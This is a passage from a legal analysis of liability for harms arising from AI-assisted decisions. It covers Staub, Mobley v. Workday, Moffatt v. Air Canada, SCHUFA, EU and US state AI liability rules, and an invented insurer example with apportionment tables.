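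An insurer's appeal process could raise the same problem. If one reviewer wrongly refuses a claim and another wrongly rejects the appeal, the draft rule would stop the first reviewer from using the second's mistake to reduce the damages.

### Mixed motives in employment law

US employment law addresses decisions made for both a wrongful and an innocent reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had declined to make Ann Hopkins a partner, partly because of sexist attitudes and partly because of complaints about how she treated staff. The Supreme Court held that the firm could avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the sexism.

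Congress changed the rule in 1991. An employee now establishes a violation by showing that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, this defence only limits the remedy. The court may still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change its conduct and award legal fees, but it may not award damages or order the employer to hire, promote or reinstate the employee.

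The same-decision defence is a but-for test with the burden of proof on the employer. Title VII does not cover insurance claims, but under a similar law that made the bonus a forbidden motive, the policyholder could show that the bonus was a motivating factor. The insurer could reply that reviewers would still have made 70 of the 80 denials without the bonus. The policyholder would then win a declaration and perhaps legal fees, but no compensation.

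This compromise is reasonable if the other reason was a good one. It would work badly if the recommendation was improper too, because the insurer could use each improper reason to excuse the other. The main opinion in *Price Waterhouse* guarded against this by requiring the employer's other reason to be legitimate.

Age discrimination law has no motivating-factor rule. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2011) notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* requires employees to prove that age was a but-for cause. An employee would lose if the employer would have dismissed them for poor work anyway. But if a manager and a piece of software both marked the employee down for being old, the employee could still win, because the test is what would have happened without age as a factor, and removing age changes both assessments.

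### The cat's paw

Sometimes the person with the improper motive does not make the decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors resented an employee's service in the Army Reserve and made reports against him. Linda Buck, who ran human resources and did not share their hostility, reviewed his file and fired him. Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, which the monkey then eats.

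Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court Upholds Cat's Paw Liability* (2011) recounts that a jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeal court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, an employer can be liable under the law protecting members of the armed services if three conditions hold:

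1. Bias against the military motivated a supervisor's act.
2. The supervisor intended the act to lead to an adverse employment decision, such as a dismissal.
3. The act was a proximate cause of that decision.

Justice Alito wanted to protect employers that investigate independently before they decide. The majority refused to make an independent investigation an automatic defence, as Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet* explains. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Proximate Cause Test for Cat's Paw Discrimination* notes that a biased report may remain a cause if the investigator considers it without finding the decision entirely justified on other grounds.

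This test suits decisions made with AI advice because it depends on whether the human review was independent enough to replace the advice as the basis for the decision. In the invented audit log, the insurer's reviewer spent 70 seconds on the claim and never opened the medical record, which is hardly an independent investigation. A reviewer who read the record and found a sound medical reason for denial would be in a much stronger position.

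### Whether an AI recommendation can be the biased report

An AI recommendation can easily meet the proximate cause condition, but the other two conditions require a motive and an intention. A claims or hiring system may produce lower scores for reservists because of patterns in its training data, without anyone wanting that result. In law, the software has no intention, so the employee would have to find a person who had one.

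That would be straightforward if a manager had deliberately set the system to mark reservists down. The manager would be in the position of the supervisors in *Staub*, and the software would deliver the biased report. It would be harder if the system had learned from old performance ratings by hostile supervisors. Those supervisors were biased, but they may have wanted to harm particular colleagues, not an applicant they never met. The vendor and the employer might not have known about the ratings.

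An employee who cannot prove intent may still have a disparate impact claim under Title VII if a practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. This is usually a better route for unintended bias because the court does not have to attribute a motive to a machine.

The insurer's case also differs from *Staub* because the person making the decision has the improper motive. The reviewer wants the bonus, while the system's recommendation may be an unintended error. A court therefore doesn't need the cat's paw rule to connect that motive to the denial. The rule would be useful if the manager had set the system to recommend refusing valid claims and an honest reviewer had trusted it.

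The naviHealth dispute more closely resembles *Staub*, because care coordinators, who reportedly had a target tied to the software's predictions, decided which cases to refer to the medical directors. Under the reasoning in *Staub*, an impartial final decision would not necessarily remove the influence of earlier steps. This is only an analogy, because the surviving naviHealth claims concern a contract, not discrimination.

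### Connecticut's rule on automated employment decisions

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) provides that an employer's use of automated technology "shall not be a defense" to a complaint of discrimination in hiring, dismissal, pay or working conditions. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality, how recent it was, its results and the employer's response. The governor signed the act on 27 May (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*, 2026), and the provision on discrimination complaints took effect on 1 October 2026.

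An employer therefore cannot defend itself against a complaint by saying that the software made the decision. Careful testing of the software may help the employer, but the act does not specify how much.

Connecticut's act covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, and defines such a factor as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome". This definition could cause trouble in an overdetermined case. If a biased manager would have rejected an applicant whatever the software recommended, the employer could argue that the recommendation altered nothing and so falls outside the definition. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the output normally affects decisions of that type. Even so, Connecticut unfortunately revived a term that the Massachusetts court had abandoned as confusing in 2021, and gave it a definition that resembles the but-for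 test.

For technology in use from October 2027, the act also requires developers to give deployers the information they need to meet new notice duties. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties. None of these provisions covers decisions about insurance claims.

### Dividing $100,000

If several parties are liable, a court first checks whether they caused separate harms. If the vendor's mistake delayed treatment by one month and the insurer's conduct delayed it by another, each might pay for the harm from the month of delay it caused. When several causes produce a single harm, most US states use comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault.

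These percentages measure more than causal responsibility. Under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, juries should consider both the nature of each party's conduct, including what the party knew and intended, and the strength of its causal connection to the harm. An expert could use the Shapley value to inform the jury about the causal connection, but not about how badly the manager behaved.

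Suppose the jury sets the damages for the worsened illness at $100,000. It assigns 30% of the responsibility to the vendor for failing to test its system, 50% to the insurer for the bonus and the cut-off, and 20% to the reviewer for not reading the medical record. The vendor then becomes insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the policyholder can collect the whole sum from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. States differ on whether the party that paid must absorb an insolvent party's share or can divide it with the other solvent parties. In injury cases, California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. The table assumes that $60,000 of the damages are economic.

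| Rule | Policyholder receives | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Reviewer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, if the vendor were solvent | $100,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Several liability | $70,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several; the insurer absorbs the vendor's share | $100,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several; solvent parties divide the vendor's share | $100,000 | $0 | $71,429 | $28,571 |
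| California's mixture; solvent parties divide the economic shortfall | $88,000 | $0 | $62,857 | $25,143 |

In the fourth row, the insurer and the reviewer divide the missing $30,000 in the ratio of their shares, 50 to 20. The insurer pays an extra $21,429 and the reviewer an extra $8,571.

The main complaint about joint and several liability is that a party with a small share of the fault may have to pay everyone's share. This is a real drawback, but under several liability the policyholder bears the loss if the vendor cannot pay, despite having done nothing wrong and had no say in choosing the vendor. The insurer chose the vendor and could have checked its finances or required it to carry liability insurance, so joint and several liability seems the better rule between a deployer and a claimant.

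It is harsher on the reviewer, who did not choose the vendor either. In practice, the insurer would probably have to cover the reviewer's share as their employer. If the policyholder had been 10% at fault, perhaps by failing to send a specialist's letter, the total award would normally fall to $90,000. Courts in many states would award nothing if the policyholder were at least half at fault.

The percentages matter as much as the rule for dealing with insolvency. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants often gave quite different shares to parties with the same features. If another jury moved ten percentage points from the insurer to the vendor on the same facts, the policyholder would lose another $10,000 under several liability.

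### California's bar on blaming the machine

The jury divides 100% of the responsibility without assigning a share to the AI system, and California has made it harder for a defendant to argue for one. *California Civil Code § 1714.46* (FindLaw), in force since January 2026, bars the vendor, the insurer and the reviewer from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and one another's comparative fault. The vendor could present the results of the insurer's trial to show that most of the denials would have happened without its recommendation. The insurer could show that the vendor skipped a necessary test. If the vendor shifted blame to the insurer, their shares of fault would change, but all of the fault would still be assigned to people and companies.

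*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, from the office of the law's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but its power depends on how courts separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones. A vendor could argue that its system had changed through learning in a way nobody could have foreseen. That is very close to arguing that the system acted autonomously, but the vendor would present it as evidence about foreseeability. The responsibility gap that Matthias described could therefore reappear in arguments about foreseeability. The policyholder would also still have to prove negligence and causation.

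### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has done more to reduce that burden, though only for certain kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from such products even if they were not at fault. The directive counts software as a product, and according to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

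Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, and the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* to expect the change on time. Austria was behind schedule, and Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

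The directive covers death, personal injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A policyholder who lost only the insurance payment could not claim under it, but one whose illness got worse might. The second policyholder would still have to persuade the court that a mistaken recommendation makes a claims system unsafe, since the directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect. This is easier to argue about diagnostic software than about billing software.

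The claim would normally be against the vendor. The insurer would count as a manufacturer if it had built the system for its own use, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it, but not simply because it paid staff a bonus.

**Disclosure.** If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, but this probably does not include rerunning the software on a changed file. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a policyholder suing only the vendor would depend on national law to obtain the insurer's log and pay records.

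**Presumptions.** The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must presume some of these in certain circumstances:

| What the claimant or court establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
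| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging functions also counts as breaking a safety rule. A claimant who says that proof is too difficult does not have to explain how the AI system works.

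The directive does not define a causal link, so national courts must decide how to treat overdetermination. Their choice could decide the policyholder's case. If "likely" means more likely than not, the trial's 25% under the but-for test would not be enough to trigger the last presumption, but the 75% to 87.5% under a rule like section 27 would be enough.

If the policyholder wins, the vendor cannot reduce the award by showing that a third party also caused the damage. It must pay in full and then try to recover some of the money from the insurer under national law. Manufacturers liable under the directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so if one is insolvent, the policyholder can still collect the full award from another that is able to pay. In California, by contrast, a vendor can argue for a smaller percentage of fault, which would reduce what it pays under several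 liability.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and would have presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) notes that the law would also have made it easier to sue over discrimination by AI in recruitment, which the product directive does not cover.

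In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

The proposal might have done little for the insurer's policyholder in any case. Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision when the AI system had only provided advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI, because the claimant can trace the harm to a human act. That is true of the reviewer's act, which passes the but-for test, but the reviewer's decision makes the vendor's or the manager's contribution difficult to prove.

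### Should courts presume causation?

The best argument for presumptions is that the defendant usually has the evidence. Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive* quotes the Commission's view that AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity can make it hard for victims to prove their case under ordinary fault rules. A policyholder cannot inspect the model or compare denials made with and without its recommendation. If the vendor will lose when nobody knows what happened, it has a good reason to keep old versions of the model and record its tests.

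*Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, warns that presumptions could tilt the balance firmly towards claimants. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the proposed directive, now withdrawn, would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The proposal did leave much to national law, but withdrawing it left in place national fault rules that already differ.

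A more serious problem is that the defendant may not have the evidence either. To rebut the presumption, a vendor would need to know about the bonus, how reviewers responded to it and whether this reviewer had opened the medical record. The insurer has that information. If the insurer is not a party to the case, the vendor might be unable to get it and so have to pay for a denial that its recommendation did not cause.

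Presumptions are therefore easiest to defend when they apply against a party that withheld evidence or failed to keep records it should have kept. The directive's presumption against a defendant who fails to disclose evidence fits this description. Its presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove is riskier, although the claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

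The debate over AI liability rules has reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over whether to bring the rules back. A new proposal would help people in the policyholder's position only if it both covered advice that a human decision maker followed and let courts order evidence from the deployer as well as the vendor.

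## Agency law: whose decision was it?

A court has to know whose conduct an insurer, its reviewer and its vendor must each answer for before it can divide damages between them. Agency law, which covers people and companies that act on behalf of others, settles much of this. It allows a policyholder to sue the insurer, and not only the reviewer, over a wrongful denial. Job applicants in the United States are now using it to sue a software company whose customers rejected them.

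### What makes someone an agent

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) sets four conditions for an agency relationship. The principal must show that it wants the agent to act for it, and the agent must agree or start doing the work. The agent must also act on the principal's behalf and be subject to the principal's control. An estate agent selling a house usually meets all four, because the owner asks for the sale, benefits from it and can change the asking price.

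The insurer's reviewer is an employee, which is one kind of agent. Section 7.07 treats agents as employees if the principal directs, or has the right to direct, how they work. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The reviewer remains liable too.

The insurer might argue that a reviewer who denied a valid claim to earn the bonus was acting for personal gain, outside the scope of the job. This argument would probably fail. Section 7.07 excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, and denials save the insurer money, which is why it pays a bonus for them. A reviewer who refused a neighbour's claim out of spite would be a harder case.

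The vendor is a separate company that decides for itself how to build its product. It may still be an agent, since lawyers and other independent businesses often are, but section 7.07 does not make a principal liable for the carelessness of an agent who is not an employee.

Software cannot be an agent in this sense, even if its makers call it one. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between persons, and the Restatement's comments describe computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in unexpected ways. When a lawyer says that an AI system acted as a company's agent, the accurate description is either that the company used a tool or that the vendor, another company, acted for it.

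| Party | Position in agency law | Who answers for its part in a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Employee | The reviewer, and the insurer vicariously |
| Manager | Employee | The manager, and the insurer vicariously |
| Vendor | Separate company, possibly an agent | The vendor, if it breached a duty of its own |
| AI system | Tool | Any person or company whose use or supply of it breached a duty |

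### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday. He says he was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

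In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Workday proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated one of their traditional functions to it, in this case rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. According to the allegations, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than applying employers' criteria by rote. By contrast, Lin explained, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent.

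Lin gave two main reasons for reading the law this way. First, earlier courts had asked what function the employer delegated, not how the agent performed it, so replacing a person with software should change nothing. Second, one of those cases involved a pension administrator that had used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. If Workday were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculation.

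The other reason came from a hypothetical that Lin put to Workday's lawyer. A vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers do not know this, so they have no intention to discriminate, and the vendor is not an employer. Without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This resembles the responsibility gap that Matthias described, but here the vendor clearly had control and the gap comes from the wording of the law.

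For causation, Lin relied on the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation that Workday trained its AI on biased data. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. That is good evidence of automation, but the law firm Seyfarth points out that a rejection may reflect an employer's own "knockout" criteria, such as a minimum qualification. Lin's distinction between Workday and a spreadsheet depends on whether the software was applying the employer's rule or Workday's, which the time of an email cannot show.

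Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She also dismissed the claim that it was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent.

### Competing on an unequal footing

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, an applicant must meet three conditions:

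1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin told the parties to work out which results count as a recommendation. The order's only immediate effect was that potential members of the collective would receive notice of the case. Workday could later ask the court to break up the collective.

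Accounts of the case often mention 1.1 billion applications but differ on what the number measures. Lin's order quotes Workday's brief, which described them as "rejected using Workday", while *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, describes them as processed. The order supports "rejected", though the word means that someone rejected the applications on the platform, not that the AI did. The figure counts applications, not people, and includes those from applicants under 40 and those sent to employers that never switched on the AI features. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the case.

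The order also avoids much of the problem of overdetermination. Many applicants would have failed to get the job whatever the AI recommended, because they lacked a qualification or a stronger candidate applied. Their claims would fail under a but-for test of the rejection. Lin instead defined the injury as having to compete on an unequal footing, which applicants can establish without showing that they would otherwise have got the job, or even that they were qualified for it.

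This is enough to ask for an order stopping the practice, but probably not to collect lost wages. Lin noted that an applicant's qualifications could affect their right to damages, which the court might consider person by person after deciding whether Workday was liable. The court would then face the but-for question again for each applicant. If the insurer's policyholders could sue on the same basis, they would complain that the insurer had not read their claims impartially, and even those with meritless claims could do so.

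### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March (HR Dive, 2026) but dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend them.

Lin allowed the amended claims to proceed in June, except for a new claim about Asian American applicants, which went beyond the changes the court had permitted. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under California's employment discrimination law if the employer using its software was not. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers at Duane Morris, Lin replied that an agent performing employment functions for an employer can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The plaintiffs could rely on California law even for jobs outside the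 state, because they alleged that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters.

Direct liability matters when the employer has done nothing wrong, because it makes the agent answer for its own part whether or not anyone sues the employer.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a page of short notices about the case, records two more rulings. Workday does not have to hand over data from its bias testing, because attorney-client privilege protects it (notice of 1 June), and it cannot immediately appeal the ruling on age claims (notice of 6 July).

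### The dispute over class certification

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, according to a Reuters report summarised in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They allege that the tools put women, disabled people, Black people and anyone over 40 at a disproportionate disadvantage.

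The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI to recognise desirable applicants using data about each employer's current employees. If an employer has mostly hired young white men, the software could learn to favour applicants who resemble them. It would not need data on race or age, because other details can stand in for them. Mobley's résumé, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and a graduation date of 1995. If the plaintiffs are right, the bias results from an employer's past preferences combined with Workday's training method, and removing either might prevent it.

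Workday denies this account of its training. It says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings in which Workday replied to the plaintiffs on 10 November. In its opposition to class certification, the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. The three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

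The other filing asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others disclosed contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

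If that is accurate, it seriously weakens the plaintiffs' case, because they have to prove both a disparity and its cause. But missing evidence does not show that the AI never scored these people. Applicants cannot see their scores. In 2025, Workday confirmed to the court that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the employer consented. Lin thought that graduation years could often stand in for missing ages. Workday's bias tests, which might bear directly on causation, are privileged. The plaintiffs' lawyers may also be partly to blame. Law360 reports that in January a judge said the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

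A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent.

### Employers with and without the AI features

Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and employers that had not. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. The comparison looks like a counterfactual test, with the second group showing what happens without the AI.

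The comparison does undermine Lin's 2024 inference that Workday's AI had plausibly caused Mobley's rejections because Workday was their "common denominator". If roughly four in five of the employers in the declarations had not enabled a challenged feature, those features cannot have caused many of the plaintiffs' rejections. A rejection through Workday's platform is therefore poor evidence that the AI had scored the applicant.

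It is much weaker evidence that the AI made no difference, because nearly all applications fail. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 8 offers per 100 applications. If a feature halved an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, the share of applications ending in rejection or silence would rise only from 92% to 96%, and the outcomes at the two groups of employers would look almost identical.

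The declarations also come from people who joined the case because employers had rejected them. Selecting people by their outcome hides differences in how often the outcome occurs. If a hospital interviewed only patients who had caught an infection, it could not tell from the interviews whether infections were more common on wards with dirty equipment than on wards with clean equipment.

Finally, the comparison has no younger applicants in it. A disparate impact claim concerns the gap between groups, so it needs four rates, much like the insurer's trial. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentages of applications that end without an offer:

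| | Applicants under 40 | Applicants 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Feature on | 86% | 92% | 6 points |

Older applicants do equally badly in both rows, as Workday says the plaintiffs did. But the gap between older and younger applicants is three times as large with the feature on, because only the younger ones benefit from it.

Even these four rates could be misleading if employers that enable the feature differ from those that do not, for example by receiving more applications per job. It would be better to compare the same employers before and after they enabled the feature, or to hide the scores from recruiters for a random sample of applications. Neither side could run the second test on past decisions, but a vendor could run it with a willing customer to measure its product's effect.

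### Control that nobody exercises

Lin's July 2024 order rests on the delegation of a function and does not cite the Restatement, which Chang argues provides a firmer basis. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal regulators' readings of ambiguous laws, and in January 2025 the regulator for employment discrimination withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang thinks the case against Workday can survive both changes because it depends on the ordinary common-law meaning of "agent".

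Control is the difficult condition to establish, because an employer cannot inspect the rules a vendor's model uses to score applicants or supervise the model as it works. Chang replies that an employer can have a right of control without using it, and quotes a comment to section 1.01 that a principal's failure to exercise the right "does not eliminate it". Employers can reconfigure Workday's features or switch them off, audit the results, override individual scores and end the contract. On this view, they keep control of the screening they have delegated, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

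The main objection is that a vendor whose methods the customer can neither see nor direct is an independent contractor, running its own business and selling the results. Chang correctly answers that under section 1.02 the label in a contract does not decide the matter, but the objection is more about the facts of the relationship. Two appeal court decisions that Chang cites in a footnote provide a better answer. They distinguish the minimal control that makes someone an agent from the much closer control that makes an agent an employee, so an independent contractor can be an agent. The objection may protect the employer from vicarious liability under section 7.07 without protecting the vendor from a law that covers "any agent".

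Some of the powers on Chang's list are weak evidence of agency, however. Any customer can stop using a spreadsheet or cancel the subscription, yet Lin held that the maker of a spreadsheet is not an agent. The Restatement's comments emphasise the right to give instructions while the work is under way. A customer that can change how the software weighs experience against qualifications has something like that right, but one that can only turn the feature on or off hardly does.

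Chang's argument is also hard to reconcile with part of Lin's reasoning. An earlier appeal court decision protected individual supervisors from personal liability, partly because employers already control their own staff. Lin distinguished Workday because nobody alleged that its customers controlled it tightly. If a later court requires control, the plaintiffs will have to show that employers had enough of it to make Workday their agent, but not so much that Workday was only applying their criteria.

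Cases are hardest when the software recommends and a person decides, as at the insurer. Chang would ask whether recruiters treat the recommendation as one input among several or almost never override it. If they almost never override it, the vendor is an agent, because its recommendation has the same weight as an automatic rejection.

Chang's test has the same flaw as the information measure of the human share, because people can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. In the insurer's trial, reviewers without a bonus overrode 30% of recommendations to deny, and those with a bonus overrode 20%. The bonus therefore makes the vendor look more like an agent under Chang's test, even though it reduces the recommendation's effect on the denial rate from 60 percentage points to 20. A court that adopted the test should ask how often decision makers override recommendations and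 also what they do when they see none.

The test also makes a vendor's legal status depend on how its customers' staff behave, so the same product could make the vendor one employer's agent but not another's. That helps Workday's argument for judging agency job by job. Lin answered in 2025 that all the older applicants share the question of whether the AI disadvantages them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations.

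California's regulations have taken a similar approach since October 2025, defining an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional function of the employer on its behalf, including through an automated decision system. These laws have no direct equivalent in insurance. To recover from an insurer's vendor, a policyholder would normally have to show that the vendor had breached a duty of its own.

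### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that uses software to communicate with the public has an even weaker case for denying responsibility for the software's statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

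Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

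The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound and needed no special theory of AI. Causation was also simple, because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer, and no employee had made a decision between the answer and that reliance. Air Canada had to pay whether the fault lay in the chatbot's design or in the information the airline had given it. If another company had supplied the chatbot, the two could have argued afterwards about who should bear the cost.

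### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law can apply to the supplier of a score without treating the supplier as an agent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender might seem to fall outside this rule if a member of staff approves each refusal.

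The EU Court of Justice considered this question in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain their score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was insufficient. The EU court reasoned that people would lose the law's protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would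 owe no explanation. Lin used much the same reasoning about the vendor that secretly screens out graduates of Black colleges.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it is based on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data, which an insurer's claims system would use.

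If the insurer operated in the EU, its vendor's recommendation could count as the decision even though the reviewer had the final say. A court would need evidence of how strongly the reviewer draws on the recommendation, and the court in *SCHUFA* did not set a percentage. Refusals that nearly always follow low scores show agreement, and in *SCHUFA* they were probably also good evidence of influence, because lenders buy scores to use them. At the insurer, the reviewer's bonus could produce the same pattern. A court that counted only how often denials followed recommendations might treat the vendor as the decision maker when the reviewer was motivated by the bonus.

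### Who answers, and for how much

Agency law attributes conduct entirely or not at all. If the reviewer wrongly denied a claim in the course of the job, the insurer is liable for the whole denial, whether the bonus contributed 10 or 50 of the 70 extra points in the denial rate. That suits a policyholder, who can sue one solvent company without working out what went on in the reviewer's mind. But the insurer's full liability is no reason to think that it caused all of the harm, or that the vendor caused none.

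Treating a vendor as an agent makes another party liable but does not settle how much responsibility each party bears. Comparative fault can divide damages in a negligence case, but Chang expects vendors and employers to divide the cost of discrimination claims mainly by contract, through indemnity clauses in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. The terms of such a clause depend on what the two companies could negotiate when they signed it, so they are not evidence of who caused the harm. A large vendor might, for example, persuade a small employer to bear the whole cost of a fault in the vendor's own model.

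The employers are not defendants in *Mobley*, although their past hiring may have shaped the scores and their recruiters may have made the final decisions. Lin has left for a later stage the question of how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms. That question would remain open even if Workday were found to be the employers' agent.
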